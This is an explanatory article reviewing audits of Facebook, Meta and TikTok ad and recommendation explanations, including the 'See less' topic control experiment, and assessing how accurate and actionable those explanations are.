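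The "may" clauses did worse. In 65 campaigns the team specified no location, yet every explanation suggested that the advertiser might want to reach people who lived in or near a named place, which was always the recipient's current location. Andreou and colleagues guess that Facebook added the location automatically and do not think it meant to mislead anyone.

Explanations were also vague about data from outside Facebook. If an advertiser targeted an attribute from a data broker, such as an income bracket, Facebook named the broker, such as Acxiom, but not the attribute. Facebook also didn't tell people on an uploaded customer list whether the advertiser had supplied their email address or phone number.

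### How an advertiser could hide a criterion

If Facebook shows the most common attribute, an advertiser can choose in advance which attribute recipients will see. The lender in the example could add "uses a mobile device", which applied to about two billion users. The audience would hardly change, but the explanation would probably show that attribute instead of football or gambling. The lender would not need to hide any exclusions, since Facebook did not show them.

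Oana Goga, one of the researchers, described in The Conversation how the team targeted an ad at volunteers by their email addresses and their interests in photography and Facebook. The explanation recipients saw gave only their interest in Facebook, which they shared with 1.3 billion other people, so they could not have guessed that somebody had picked them out individually.

The experiments show that this kind of concealment was possible, but not that any advertiser used it. They could hardly have shown that, because a successful attempt produces what looks like an ordinary, bland explanation.

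The gap also affected people who used the explanations as data. *An Analysis of United States Online Political Advertising Transparency* (2019) relied on explanations that ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, had gathered from volunteers, and had to include a warning that these explanations showed only part of what political advertisers had selected.

### The page of inferred interests

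Facebook also had an Ad Preferences page, which listed the attributes it had inferred about a person. Andreou and colleagues had their extension read this page daily for each volunteer. Volunteers had between 4 and 893 attributes listed, with a median of 153, and 93% of the attributes were interests. About 4% of a person's attributes changed each day, but the page kept no history.

Facebook gave a reason for each interest, but 97% of these reasons were too vague to act on. For example, Facebook told people they had liked a page or clicked an ad related to the interest, without identifying the page or ad. The reasons may still have been accurate. In one small test, the team created a new account and liked 22 pages about politics and television. Facebook inferred 27 interests and attributed each to a liked page, and the team found no errors.

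The omissions were more serious. For 24 of the 35 volunteers, ad explanations revealed a total of 205 attributes that had never appeared on the page. The daily check may have missed some that appeared there for less than a day. To rule this out, the team bought ads aimed at attributes missing from volunteers' pages, and several ads reached their targets with an explanation that confirmed the match. Attributes from data brokers never appeared on anyone's page.

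ProPublica had reported the same omission in December 2016. It found nearly 600 broker categories in the list Facebook gave advertisers and none in what Facebook showed users. Facebook replied that the brokers sold the same categories on many other platforms, and that people could opt out with the brokers directly. To opt out with one broker, Datalogix, people had to mail a written request with a copy of a government ID. Facebook stopped offering brokers' attributes to advertisers after the audit came out.

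### Is a short explanation good enough?

Facebook defended the button in a reply to Quartz. Matt Hural, a product manager, said people had consistently told the company they preferred "a few reasons" so they could adjust their settings. Facebook added that it reviews ads before they run, which should catch malicious advertisers, and that it was fixing the error about location. It wanted to keep the word "may" because its own algorithm can add reasons the advertiser never chose.

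The researchers reasonably accept that a full list could overwhelm people and that a short explanation may be more useful. But that doesn't determine which attribute to show. If 90% of users have one attribute and 1% have another, a recipient learns much more from the rare one in the same number of words. Facebook appeared to choose the common one. Its trust in ad review is also hard to share, because ProPublica had managed to buy a housing ad in 2016 that excluded African-Americans, Hispanics and Asian-Americans.

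Adrian Colyer, who summarised the audit on his blog, wrote that advertisers don't want competitors to learn how they target, a defence Facebook had not made to Quartz. He expected some obfuscation for that reason, "Just perhaps not this much." Trade secrecy could justify a vaguer explanation, but not one that cites a location the advertiser never chose.

The audit's sample of 35 acquaintances was a tiny fraction of Facebook's users. Andreou and colleagues reply that a single counterexample is enough to disprove the claim that explanations are always complete, though no sample could prove it. Colyer noted that a counterexample shows only that explanations *sometimes* fail. How often they failed depends on how many advertisers combined attributes, which the audit could not measure. Still, the explanations' limit of one attribute held across all 26,173 ads, so it was probably a rule of the system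 rather than an occasional fault.

### The changes of 2019

Facebook revised the button twice in 2019. In March, *Why Am I Seeing This? We Have an Answer for You* (Sethuraman, 2019) announced more detail about uploaded lists, such as when the advertiser uploaded the information and whether a marketing partner was involved. In July, *Understand Why You're Seeing Certain Ads* (Thulasi, 2019) said that the tool had highlighted "one or two of the most relevant reasons" and would now show more, including the interests that matched a person to the ad. A new tab in Ad Preferences named businesses that had uploaded a list with the person's details. According to Digiday's *Ad buyers see gaps in Facebook's new ad-transparency tool*, people could now see whether an advertiser had their email address or phone number.

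These changes addressed several of the audit's complaints, although Facebook credited user feedback for them. Goga's group later bought more test ads and reported in *Exploring the Online Micro-targeting Practices of Small, Medium, and Large Businesses* (Chouaki, Bouzenia and colleagues, 2022) that the explanations correctly reflected the interests and demographics the group had chosen. The paper still cites the one-attribute limit from the earlier work.

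Facebook also made explanations harder to collect in bulk by blocking clicks generated by software. Before that, ProPublica's extension had opened the explanations automatically and gathered more than 100,000 political ads from over 16,000 volunteers.

### "Your activity"

In February 2023 Meta began to explain its own part in deciding which ads people see. Pavón (2023) announced in *Increasing Our Ads Transparency* that the tool would summarise, by topic, how a person's activity on and off Meta's services "may inform" the models that deliver ads. The explanation now has sections called "Advertiser choices" and "Your activity". Meta extended the change to Instagram's feed in October 2023, Stories in May 2024 and Reels in April 2025.

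Meta's engineers found the new section difficult to build because the ad models make unintuitive connections between activity and ads, the system chains several models together, and an explanation has to be ready in one or two seconds (Cai, Shenoy and Gupta, 2023, *Algorithmic Transparency in Personalized Advertising*). According to *Why am I Still Seeing This* (Castleman and Korolova, 2024), models similar to those that inform ad delivery produce the list of activities. "Your activity" is therefore an estimate of what influenced the ad models' estimates, so the word "may" is accurate.

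Benzaamia and colleagues traced the effect of both redesigns in 38,011 explanations that German Facebook users received between 2017 and 2025. They conclude that the 2023 version separates the advertiser's choices from Meta's more clearly, but gives less detail and is less open about where the data came from. In their sample from September 2024 to March 2025, nearly 99% of Facebook's explanations named a specific value, but about 89% concerned demographics, time or location, so a "precise" explanation may give only an age range and a country. These shares are rough because the extension captured Facebook's explanations only partially. Explanations for uploaded lists again did not show which identifier the advertiser had used.

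An outsider who buys an ad can still check "Advertiser choices", but has nothing to check "Your activity" against. Comparing explanations of the same ad can help a little. Benzaamia and colleagues did this on YouTube. They ran 60 searches, such as "Rent a car", from four new profiles and found 11 ads that all four received. For these ads, YouTube consistently gave "Search Terms" as a reason to the profile with personalisation and search history switched on, but gave the other three only the time of day and general location. YouTube probably used the searches for all four profiles but disclosed this to only one. The team had not bought the ads, so it could not confirm how the advertisers had targeted them.

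On Facebook, Castleman and Korolova suspect that AI-mediated targeting is why so many of the ad explanations they collected were generic.

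## Meta's "See less" control and ad explanations when AI chooses the audience

Meta built its ad topic control, and the "Advertiser choices" part of its ad explanations, for advertisers who describe the people they want to reach. A nappy company would pick the interest "Parenting", Facebook would show the ads to people it had assigned that interest, and anyone tired of them could ask to see fewer. Meta now encourages advertisers to skip the description and let its models find the buyers. In early 2024, Castleman and Korolova of Princeton University ran a randomised experiment to test whether the older tools still do what Meta tells users they do. They present the explanations as one way Meta upholds its "Transparency & Control" pillar.

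### How Advantage+ finds an audience

Advantage+ is Meta's brand for a set of automated advertising tools that it announced in August 2022. The tool that chooses who sees an ad is Advantage+ audience. For a nappy company that wants more online orders, it works roughly like this:

1. The company sets limits that the system must respect. According to Meta's *Advantage+ audience*, a page for developers updated in June 2026, these include location, minimum age, language and lists of people to exclude.
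2. The company can suggest an audience, such as people aged 25 to 35, but it doesn't have to, and the system can look beyond the suggestion.
3. The system looks at who has responded before. Its evidence includes past conversions (orders, or whatever else the company wants people to do), reactions to earlier ads, and visits recorded by the Meta Pixel, a piece of code on the company's website that reports visitors to Meta.
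4. It looks for other people who behave similarly, and bids to show them the ad in the usual auctions.

Jon Loomer's *Advantage+ Audience Best Practices Guide*, a marketing trainer's advice to advertisers, adds that the system should first try people who already know the company, then search more widely. None of this requires anyone to use the label "Parenting".

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an ad's eligible audience, everyone who meets the advertiser's criteria, from its actual audience, the people who see it. Blocking an interest removes a person from the eligible audience for ads aimed at that interest. If the nappy company named no interest, the person stays in its ad's eligible audience, and the auction goes ahead as before, with Meta's models controlling every value in it.

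To reduce such ads, Meta would have to recognise from an ad's content that it is about parenting, and withhold it from people who had pressed the button. Meta has a similar control for ads about social issues, elections or politics, though Instagram tells users that they may still see ones that lack a "Paid for by" disclaimer. That control seems to depend on a label attached to the ad, so it should work whether the advertiser or the AI chose the audience. Nappy ads have no such disclaimer, but Meta could use a model to classify them, and may already do so.

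### What the help text promises

Facebook's help page, as Castleman and Korolova recorded it in 2024, told people who pressed "See less" that "you won't get as many ads about that topic". It added that "advertisers can't target you based on an interest in it", but that some ads on the topic might still appear. A pop-up message said the change would come "soon".

Meta's text makes two predictions. The first, about the outcome, is that people who press the button will see a smaller share of ads on the topic than they otherwise would. Meta doesn't say how large the drop will be or when it will happen, so a small drop after two weeks would fulfil this prediction. The second, about the mechanism, is that the blocked interest will no longer appear among the advertiser's choices in that person's ad explanations. The second prediction could hold even if the first fails, and this is the likely result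 if the AI finds the audience without using interests.

Meta's own announcement makes it hard for the company to argue that the control was only ever meant to stop targeting by interest. In November 2021 Meta said it would remove thousands of sensitive targeting options and expand the topic control. ZDNet's *Facebook to remove some ad targeting functions by January* quotes its reason for the expansion, which was that even after the removal, people "may still see ad content they aren't interested in". So Meta offered the control partly as a remedy for ads that arrive without sensitive targeting. At the time the control covered politics, parenting, alcohol and pets, and Inquirer's *Facebook plans to remove thousands of sensitive ad-targeting options* reported that gambling and weight loss would follow in early 2022.

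Google is more open than Meta about the limits of its equivalent setting. Its *Customize your ads experience* tells users that the setting doesn't block topics and that their browsing data can sometimes affect the preferences they set.

### The experiment

Castleman and Korolova recruited 201 Facebook users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They assigned the topic Parenting to 110 parents who lived with a child under ten. They assigned Body Weight Control to the other 91, who had dieted in the past, listed fitness as a hobby and exercised at least sometimes. They chose these topics because both kinds of ad can hurt people. Weight-loss ads had worsened anxiety among people with a history of disordered eating, and women had described being unable to escape ads about pregnancy and children's health that made them relive a trauma.

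The study had three rounds, about a week apart:

- In Round 0, participants shared eight ads from their Facebook feed. The researchers then asked everyone who had seen no ads on their topic to visit the websites of advertisers such as Pampers or WeightWatchers. This applied to 62 people in Parenting and 79 in Body Weight Control.
- In Round 1, the researchers asked a randomly chosen half of each topic group to press "See less" for their topic. Everyone then shared seven ads, which for those who had pressed the button meant ads seen immediately afterwards.
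- In Round 2, the researchers repeated the request to visit advertisers' websites, and everyone shared another seven ads.

This produced 3,868 ads, each with its "Why am I seeing this ad?" text. The researchers scored every ad by hand: 1 if it was directly related to the topic, 0.5 if it was somewhat related and 0 if it was unrelated. Childcare scored 1 for Parenting, for example, and toys scored 0.5. A person's share of related ads in a round is the average of the scores:

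r = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Someone who saw one childcare ad, one toy ad and five unrelated ads would have a share of 1.5 / 7, or about 0.21. The average shares were:

| Group | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parenting, pressed "See less" | 0.163 | 0.108 | 0.139 |
| Parenting, comparison group | 0.130 | 0.123 | 0.191 |
| Body Weight Control, pressed "See less" | 0.038 | 0.060 | 0.114 |
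| Body Weight Control, comparison group | 0.029 | 0.120 | 0.161 |

To estimate the effect of the button, one can take the change from Round 0 to Round 2 among people who pressed it and subtract the change in the comparison group:

Parenting: (0.139 − 0.163) − (0.191 − 0.130) = −0.085

Body Weight Control: (0.114 − 0.038) − (0.161 − 0.029) = −0.056

Both differences are in the direction Meta promised. For Parenting, the share fell slightly among people who pressed the button and rose among those who didn't. For Body Weight Control, it rose in both groups, but less among people who pressed the button.

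Castleman and Korolova then tested whether differences like these could easily be due to chance. They used the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks every participant's change from the largest fall to the largest rise and checks whether one group tends to rank lower. The p-values were 0.229 for Parenting and 0.129 for Body Weight Control. Because the study ran four of these tests, they adjusted the values to 0.305 and 0.258. Neither is below their threshold of 0.1, which is more lenient than the usual 0.05.

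### How much the null result can support

The paper's abstract accurately reports that the control "does not significantly reduce" ads on the two topics. Its discussion says the control was shown to be ineffective, but the data don't support that, because the study could easily have missed a useful effect.

Only 46 people pressed "See less" for Parenting and 28 for Body Weight Control. On plausible assumptions, a study with seven ads per person would need more than 100 people in each group to detect even a halving of related ads. The measure is also coarse, since one extra childcare ad raises a person's share of related ads in a round by 0.14, more than the estimated effect for either topic. Most people in the Body Weight Control group started with no related ads, so for them the button could only prevent a rise.

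The results for the two topics are more favourable to Meta combined than separately. Stouffer's method, a standard way to pool separate tests, gives a combined p-value of about 0.05 if the original tests were two-sided and 0.09 if they were one-sided, both below the study's own threshold. The calculation assumes that the ranks point the same way as the averages, and nobody planned it in advance, so the data don't prove either that the button works or that it doesn't.

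The estimates are also uncertain in both directions for other reasons. People assigned to press the button for Parenting happened to start with a higher share of related ads than the comparison group (0.163 against 0.130), and a group that starts high by chance tends to fall back. Comparing only the final round gives smaller gaps, 0.052 for Parenting and 0.047 for Body Weight Control. In Round 1, people who had just pressed the button for Body Weight Control had half the comparison group's share of related ads. Either the button acts almost at once, or chance can produce gaps of that size in groups this small.

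Castleman and Korolova also don't explain why only 28 people pressed the button for Body Weight Control, when half of 91 is about 45. If the rest dropped out or ignored the request, and the analysis excluded them or counted them in the comparison group, the two groups were no longer fully random. They also pool the main study with a pilot that had no Round 0, so the comparison of changes may cover fewer than 201 people.

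### Sending people to advertisers' websites

The visits to advertisers' websites are the most debatable part of the design. Castleman and Korolova needed them because few participants were seeing ads on their topic, so the control would have had little to reduce. The visits probably explain much of the rise in weight-related ads, from 3% to 16% in the comparison group.

Because the researchers asked people in both groups to make these visits, the comparison between the groups is still fair. But advertisers commonly target people who have visited their websites, and Advantage+ treats such visits as evidence of interest, so the experiment tested whether an explicit request for fewer ads can outweigh a fresh implicit signal of interest. The researchers argue that browsing shouldn't weaken the control, and Facebook doesn't warn users in its help text that it might. Still, someone who presses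 "See less" and then stays away from diet websites could get a better result than these participants did.

The second set of visits may have introduced a bias. The paper's wording is unclear about whether the researchers sent the same people back or chose again based on who had seen no related ads in Round 1. If they chose again, people for whom the button had worked were more likely to be sent to a website that would undo its effect.

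Participants also had no particular reason to want fewer of these ads, so the study can't show how well the control works for the people who need it most. A parent who presses "See less" because a researcher asked may still linger on an ad for a toy their child would like. Someone who presses it after a miscarriage might scroll past quickly, which implicitly supports the request, or might be unable to look away.

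Castleman and Korolova took "soon" to mean within a couple of weeks, but they made their last measurement about one week after users pressed "See less", so they would have missed a slower effect.

The experiment does establish that the button didn't make the ads go away. For people who had pressed it, related ads still made up 11% to 14% of what they saw a week later. Compared with the other participants' final shares, that may be a reduction of about a quarter or no reduction.

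### Does the button work less well for mothers?

Castleman and Korolova expected the control to be weaker for people Facebook would associate with the topic anyway. For Parenting, they defined this group as women aged 25 to 45. Among participants who pressed the button, these women's share of parenting ads rose from 0.155 to 0.183, while everyone else's fell from 0.187 to 0.041. This was the study's only significant result (adjusted p = 0.085).

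The pattern was the reverse for Body Weight Control. The share in the associated group (women aged 18 to 59 and men aged 40 to 59) rose from 0.051 to 0.093. The share among other people rose much more, from 0.010 to 0.214, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.995).

These subgroups were tiny. The average for everyone who pressed the button lies between the averages of the two subgroups, and its position shows roughly how many people were in each. By this estimate, only about 12 to 14 people were outside the associated group for Parenting, and about five to nine for Body Weight Control, so a few people could have caused the jump to 0.214 for Body Weight Control.

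The comparison also includes only people who pressed "See less". If parenting ads aimed at young women were increasing that fortnight, whether or not the women pressed the button, mothers would have had worse results than other participants even if the button worked equally well for both groups. Ruling this out would require comparing mothers who pressed the button with mothers who didn't.

The hypothesis is reasonable because a system that learns from past customers' behaviour will probably keep showing nappy ads to women in a certain age range, whether or not it uses an interest called "Parenting".

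### One woman's ads over two months

An earlier test by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, followed a single person for much longer. *Algorithms of trauma* (2021), published by EDRi, a European network of such groups, describes the case of "Joanna", a young mother who had lost a parent to cancer and felt that Facebook was feeding her anxiety about health. With Piotr Sapieżyński of Northeastern University, Panoptykon analysed more than 2,000 ads in her feed over two months. About one in five concerned health, and some showed terminally ill children. Facebook had assigned her 21 health-related interests, including "oncology" and "genetic disorder".

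Joanna switched off the health interests and asked to see fewer ads about parenting. Ads targeted at the interests she had removed stopped, but Facebook inferred new interests, such as "Intensive Care Unit" and "Magnetic Resonance Imaging". Parenting ads declined at first and then returned, and advertisers could use the new interests "Parenting" and "Childcare" to reach her. After two months, the number of disturbing ads was nearly back to its original level. Joanna also used her rights under EU data protection law to ask Facebook which data particular ads were based on, but by October 2021 she had received no meaningful answer.

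With one participant and no comparison group, Panoptykon couldn't rule out that the number of ads would have gone up and down anyway. The changes in Joanna's interests are harder to dismiss, because they show how a control can work as designed and still fail. Facebook removed the labels she objected to, but its models produced similar ones from the same behaviour. An experiment that ended after a week would also miss the recovery in the number of ads, and might mistake the dip for success.

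Advertisers can also exploit overlapping labels. Facebook removed targeting options such as inferred political leaning before the 2022 US midterm elections. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) found that major political advertisers still reached similar groups ahead of the vote by using seemingly innocuous criteria that closely tracked political and racial divides.

Panoptykon returned to Joanna's account in June and July 2023 to test suggested posts instead of ads. According to Panoptykon Foundation's *Martwisz się o zdrowie?* (2023), 1,416 of more than 2,500 suggested posts were about death, illness or other subjects she had called toxic, an average of 27 a day. For a week she pressed "I don't want to see this" on every post about death or illness, but she noticed no improvement afterwards. Sapieżyński explained that her history still resembled that of people who engage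 with such posts, so Facebook's algorithm predicted that she would too. "See less" is a setting for ads, so the test isn't direct evidence about it, but in both cases the suspected cause is that behaviour outweighs a stated preference.

### Explanations that lead to no control

If "See less" doesn't stop an ad, the explanation behind it ought to help the person find a setting that will. Castleman and Korolova sorted explanations by whether they did this:

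| Type of explanation | What it lists | Control it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Interest-based | An interest, such as pizza | "See less" for that topic |
| Activity-based | A visit to the advertiser's website, an uploaded customer list or similarity to existing customers | The settings for such audiences |
| Generic | Only age, gender, language or a country | None |

A person can act on the explanation that a clothing company wanted to reach people who had visited its website, but can do little about the explanation that a newspaper wanted to reach adults in the United States.

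The researchers looked first at local ads, such as those for a nearby event, a house for sale or a clinic with a local phone number. They expected the explanations to mention the place or an activity connecting the person with the advertiser. Instead, 67% of the explanations were generic, 17% were interest-based and 16% were activity-based. Most explanations were also generic for the 222 ads in Round 2 that were related to participants' assigned topics, so people who had asked to see less of a topic usually couldn't learn why they were still seeing it.

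These results are strong evidence that many explanations aren't actionable, but weaker evidence that they are unfaithful. If a company asked for all adults in the United States and let the AI choose among them, then "adults in the United States" is a true and complete account of what the company chose. It leaves out Meta's part in the selection, which the "Your activity" section is meant to cover. The researchers' criteria for sorting explanations have no category for that section, so an explanation they counted as generic may have included a list of topics elsewhere on the screen. Such a list is still hard to act on, because it doesn't tell the person which control would have prevented the ad.

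When announcing that section, Pavón also promised more links from explanations to the ad settings page. The links make the settings easier to reach, but someone who follows one from a generic explanation still has to guess which setting to change.

EU law may require platforms to disclose more. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) argues that the law's definition of a recommender system, one that suggests or prioritises information, includes systems that select ads. On that reading, platforms must describe the main parameters of ad delivery as well as the criteria each advertiser picked. This would cover the part of the decision that a generic explanation leaves out, but a general description in the terms and conditions wouldn't tell Joanna why she saw a particular ad.

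### Was AI targeting the cause?

Castleman and Korolova attribute both problems to the shift towards AI-mediated targeting. This is plausible, but Meta doesn't disclose which ads use Advantage+, either publicly or in the ad explanations. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't reliably tell whether Advantage+ was behind the generic explanations.

The local ads are less convincing evidence than they appear. Meta's current documentation lists location among the limits that Advantage+ must respect. A gym in Phoenix that used the tool and limited its ads to Phoenix should therefore get an explanation that mentions Phoenix. If the explanation gives only the United States, perhaps the gym set no local limit and trusted the AI to find people nearby, or perhaps Meta's explanation left the city out. Only the gym's trust in the AI would support the researchers' account. (The 2018 audit found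 the opposite fault, when explanations named a place that the advertiser hadn't chosen.)

Generic targeting is also older than Advantage+. *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (Ali, Goetzen and colleagues, 2023) used ads collected from 132 American users between November 2021 and September 2022, mostly before Meta announced the new tools. It found that 22% of problematic ads, such as scams and clickbait, had no specific targeting, so every adult in the country was eligible to see them. These ads still reached some demographic groups more than others, so Meta's delivery system was already choosing the audience. Joanna's test, in which parenting ads returned after she asked for fewer, took place in 2021.

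Another finding was that, among ads related to participants' topics in Round 2, activity-based explanations were more common for people who had pressed "See less". Castleman and Korolova see this as consistent with AI-mediated targeting, but there is a simpler explanation. The activity-based category includes ads that an advertiser deliberately aimed at visitors to its website, and the researchers had sent many participants to such websites. Pressing the button may have removed ads targeted by interest, leaving a larger proportion based on activity. If so, the control was working in the narrow way described in the second half of its help text.

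The evidence therefore supports a broad version of the hypothesis better than a narrow one. Meta's models learn from behaviour and play a large part in determining who sees an ad, and a control based on named interests affects only part of that process. This was already true before 2022. Advantage+ has probably made it more common, but neither the experiment nor Panoptykon's case study measured by how much.

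Researchers could test the narrow version by buying ads. Imana and colleagues studied a different part of Meta's system by running the same ad in pairs, with one condition changed. A team could likewise run two copies of a parenting ad, one aimed at the interest "Parenting" and the other left to Advantage+, and count how often each reached volunteers who had pressed "See less". If the control stopped the first copy and not the second, the researchers' explanation would be right. Any advertiser can make this comparison because Meta lets them switch Advantage+ audience on or off. Getting either copy delivered to enough volunteers would be the difficult part.

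### What has changed since 2024

Meta does not appear to have responded publicly to the Princeton study, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment by early December 2026. The closest thing to a check on the explanation results is a set of ad explanations that Benzaamia and colleagues collected in Germany up to March 2025. Those explanations also consisted mostly of demographics, time and location.

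Meta has made AI-mediated targeting the default in more cases. Since version 23 of the interface that advertisers' software uses to place ads, a new set of ads with standard targeting uses Advantage+ audience unless the advertiser turns it off. An advertiser who wants narrower targeting has to specify whether to use the tool. When it is on, an advertiser can suggest an age range such as 25 to 35, but can't enforce a minimum age above 25 or a maximum below 65. If "Advertiser choices" lists only the enforced limits, more explanations will probably be generic, and fewer will point to a control.

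## Explanations of why a post or video was recommended

An ad explanation can at least include what the advertiser chose, and a researcher can check that part by buying an ad. The creator of an ordinary post may add hashtags but doesn't pick the audience, so an explanation of why the post appeared in someone's feed can only describe the platform's ranking. TikTok explains in its *Introduction to the TikTok recommendation system* that it combines many signals into one prediction score per video and shows the videos with the highest scores, but a person who asks why a video appeared gets a few stock sentences.

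Such explanations leave out much of how a video was chosen. Suppose a cooking video scores 0.90: 0.45 because the person watches cooking videos to the end, 0.25 because the video is popular, and 0.20 because they have liked similar ones. Anything above 0.60 appears in the feed. (The numbers are invented, and real models rarely add up so neatly.) Without the likes, the video would score 0.70 and still appear. Without its popularity, it would score 0.65 and still appear. Without the watching, it would score 0.45 and be left out. "You liked similar videos" would therefore name a real input that didn't change the outcome.

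### TikTok's "Why this video"

TikTok announced its explanation tool on 20 December 2022. A viewer opens the share panel on a video, taps a question mark labelled "Why this video" and sees a list of reasons. TikTok's *Learn why a video is recommended For You* (2022) gives four kinds:

- the person's interactions, such as videos they watched, liked or shared, comments they posted, and searches
- accounts they follow, or that TikTok suggests to them
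- content posted recently in their region
- content that is popular in their region

TikTok called this a step towards "meaningful transparency" and promised more detail later. *TikTok to Begin Showing Users Why a Video Was Recommended to Them*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, welcomed the tool but compared its vague wording to the ad explanations of Google and Meta, and suggested that the Digital Services Act had prompted it. If so, TikTok went further than it had to, at least in form, because Article 27 requires only a general description of the ranking, not a reason for each video.

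A reporter for the news site dot.LA tried TikTok's tool for a week and a half after the launch. The reasons it gave for recommending a Christmas sangria recipe were "you shared similar videos" and "this video is popular in your country". The reporter did send recipes to friends, but couldn't tell whether "similar" referred to the recipe, the song or the number of likes. Many videos had no explanation at all, including the one the reporter most wanted explained, a Washington State agency's clip about an obscure fish. The "learn more" link led to an article from June 2020.

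TikTok (2023) says it deliberately mixes in videos that don't seem relevant to a person's expressed interests. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) estimated how common such videos are, using viewing histories donated by 347 people. They counted a video as personalised if it was connected to something the person had done before, for instance if it shared a hashtag with a video they had recently liked. By that measure, 30% to 50% of a user's first thousand videos were personalised. For many of the others, the most accurate explanation might be that TikTok was trying something out, which its list of explanations didn't include.

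### Comparing the reasons with an account's history

Ordinary users rarely remember everything they have liked or commented on, so they cannot easily check TikTok's explanations for its recommendations. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, avoided this problem by using sock-puppet accounts, whose every action they controlled. According to Mosnar and colleagues, some accounts liked videos, shared them or followed creators, and others did not engage.

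The scripts collected a large set of recommended videos, together with TikTok's explanations where it offered them. The team compared each stated reason with the video's metadata and the account's activity to check whether the explanations were accurate and comprehensive.

Some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country", appeared in every explanation. They may often have been true, since TikTok has little other information about a new account. But because they appeared every time, they couldn't explain why TikTok recommended one video rather than another.

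The personal reasons were worse, because many of them contradicted the accounts' behaviour. One account had never commented on anything, yet TikTok gave it the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of all the videos it recommended. If that percentage includes videos without an explanation, the false reason appeared in an even larger share of the explanations TikTok gave. For example, if TikTok explained four in five videos, the share would be more than 40%.

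Results from one account can't show how often ordinary users get false reasons, and users who comment a lot would get fewer false reasons of this kind. But errors on a third of that account's videos are hard to dismiss as occasional glitches.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, say that Mousavi and colleagues pressed "Share" on every video to obtain its web address, and warn that TikTok may treat this as a sign of interest. Collecting the explanations also requires opening the share panel. It is therefore hard to judge whether "You shared similar videos" was an accurate reason for these accounts. This problem doesn't affect the finding about comments.

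### Why a history can refute a reason but not confirm it

As a reason for a recommendation, "You commented on similar videos" contains three claims:

1. The account commented on some videos.
2. The new video resembles them.
3. Those comments helped to get the new video recommended.

If any of these is false, so is the explanation. Mousavi and colleagues knew the first was false, so they could reject the explanation without knowing anything about TikTok's models.

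TikTok might show an eleventh cooking video, with the same explanation, to an account that has commented on ten others. The first claim, that the user commented on other videos, is true. Whether those videos are "similar" depends on what TikTok means by the word, which it doesn't disclose. The important claim is the third, that the comments led to the recommendation. The account's history can't establish whether they did, because someone who comments on cooking videos has usually watched them too, and watching alone might have been enough.

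An explanation can even pass the check by luck. If TikTok attached the phrase about comments to a third of all videos at random, every account that had ever commented would find it consistent with its own history. Researchers can detect this only by comparing how often commenters and non-commenters see the phrase. The 34% puts a ceiling on how much the phrase could reveal:

P(phrase | commented) / P(phrase | never commented) ≤ 1 / 0.34 ≈ 2.9

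So even if commenters saw the phrase on every video, its appearance would at most roughly triple the odds that an account had commented. If half of all accounts had commented at some point, the phrase would raise that probability from 50% to about 75% at best. (This assumes that other silent accounts got the phrase as often as this one.)

To test the third claim, researchers would need two accounts with the same history, and would then have only one of them comment on cooking videos. Kaplan and colleagues have cloned TikTok accounts, so such a test is feasible. It would show whether commenting tends to lead to more cooking videos being recommended, but not whether it caused any particular recommendation.

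### Innocent readings

TikTok may not have intended to mislead anyone. Without internal records, the most likely explanation for the error is the template. TikTok's launch post groups watching, liking, sharing, commenting and searching into one category. If the software found that some interaction had raised a video's score and then picked a stock phrase for that category, an account that had only watched videos could get the phrase about comments.

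The model may instead have learned from the behaviour of users with similar histories, as recommender systems commonly do. If those users had commented on videos like this one, the accurate explanation would have been "People like you commented on similar videos".

TikTok's explanation that a video is similar to ones the user commented on can't be true for an account with no comments. This holds even if "similar" is defined loosely to include topic, length, music or popularity, because there are no commented-on videos to compare with the new one.

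Social Media Today reported at the launch that TikTok told users in the in-app prompt that the reasons "may include" those listed. Under the definitions in the 2018 Facebook audit, this hedge makes a false reason "misleading" rather than "incorrect". The hedge is reasonable where it is uncertain which inputs affected the ranking. It is a poor excuse for false claims about an account's past activity, because TikTok can look up whether someone has commented.

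TikTok's records might have been faulty, but the gaps that Mosnar and colleagues found in its records of likes and follows would cause it to leave out true reasons, not to cite comments that were never made. A mix-up with another account on the same device could produce such a false reason, but Kaplan and colleagues guarded against this by resetting the advertising ID and the app's data before each experiment.

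These readings make deliberate deception less likely, but they don't make the explanation true. The audit also doesn't show that TikTok ignored the account's behaviour when it chose the videos. The ranking may have worked as intended even though the explanation of it was wrong, and an auditor who relied on that explanation to learn how the ranking works would draw the wrong conclusion.

### How often platforms supply evidence

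TikTok's false reason would have been easy to spot if the phrase had linked to the comments it referred to, because the list would have been empty. In *Behind the Feed*, Guo and Wei (2026) examined how often platforms provide this kind of evidence. In the mobile apps of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn, they recorded 210 "transparency cues", meaning labels, menus, settings and help pages that tell users about recommendations, ads or content moderation. Removing duplicates left 74 distinct types.

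They coded each cue on three dimensions. Design form covers where the cue is and how many actions it takes to reach it. Information content covers what kind of explanation the cue gives, how specific it is, and whether it links to a history, log or public archive. User agency covers what a person can do in response, whether they can contest the decision, and whether the platform states what their action will change.

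| Cues | About recommendations | About ads | About content moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 114 | 67 | 29 |
| Visible alongside the content | 10 (9%) | 24 (36%) | 4 (14%) |
| Linked to a history, log or archive | 8 (7%) | 17 (25%) | 4 (14%) |
| Offering a way to contest | 2 (2%) | 0 (0%) | 9 (31%) |

Recommendations rank last for visibility and evidence. Guo and Wei attribute the better figures for ads partly to established disclosure systems such as public ad archives. They also write that recommendation cues are less often contestable than advertising cues, but they counted two contestable recommendation cues and no contestable advertising cues, which is too few to support a ranking in either direction.

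When a cue was not visible alongside the content, people typically needed two actions to reach it through a menu, four through settings and five through help pages. Guo and Wei call this "compliance by displacement", meaning that a platform can technically provide an explanation but put it where few people will see it. Of all cues, 55% offered no direct action, and only 9% showed what a choice would cover or how long it would last.

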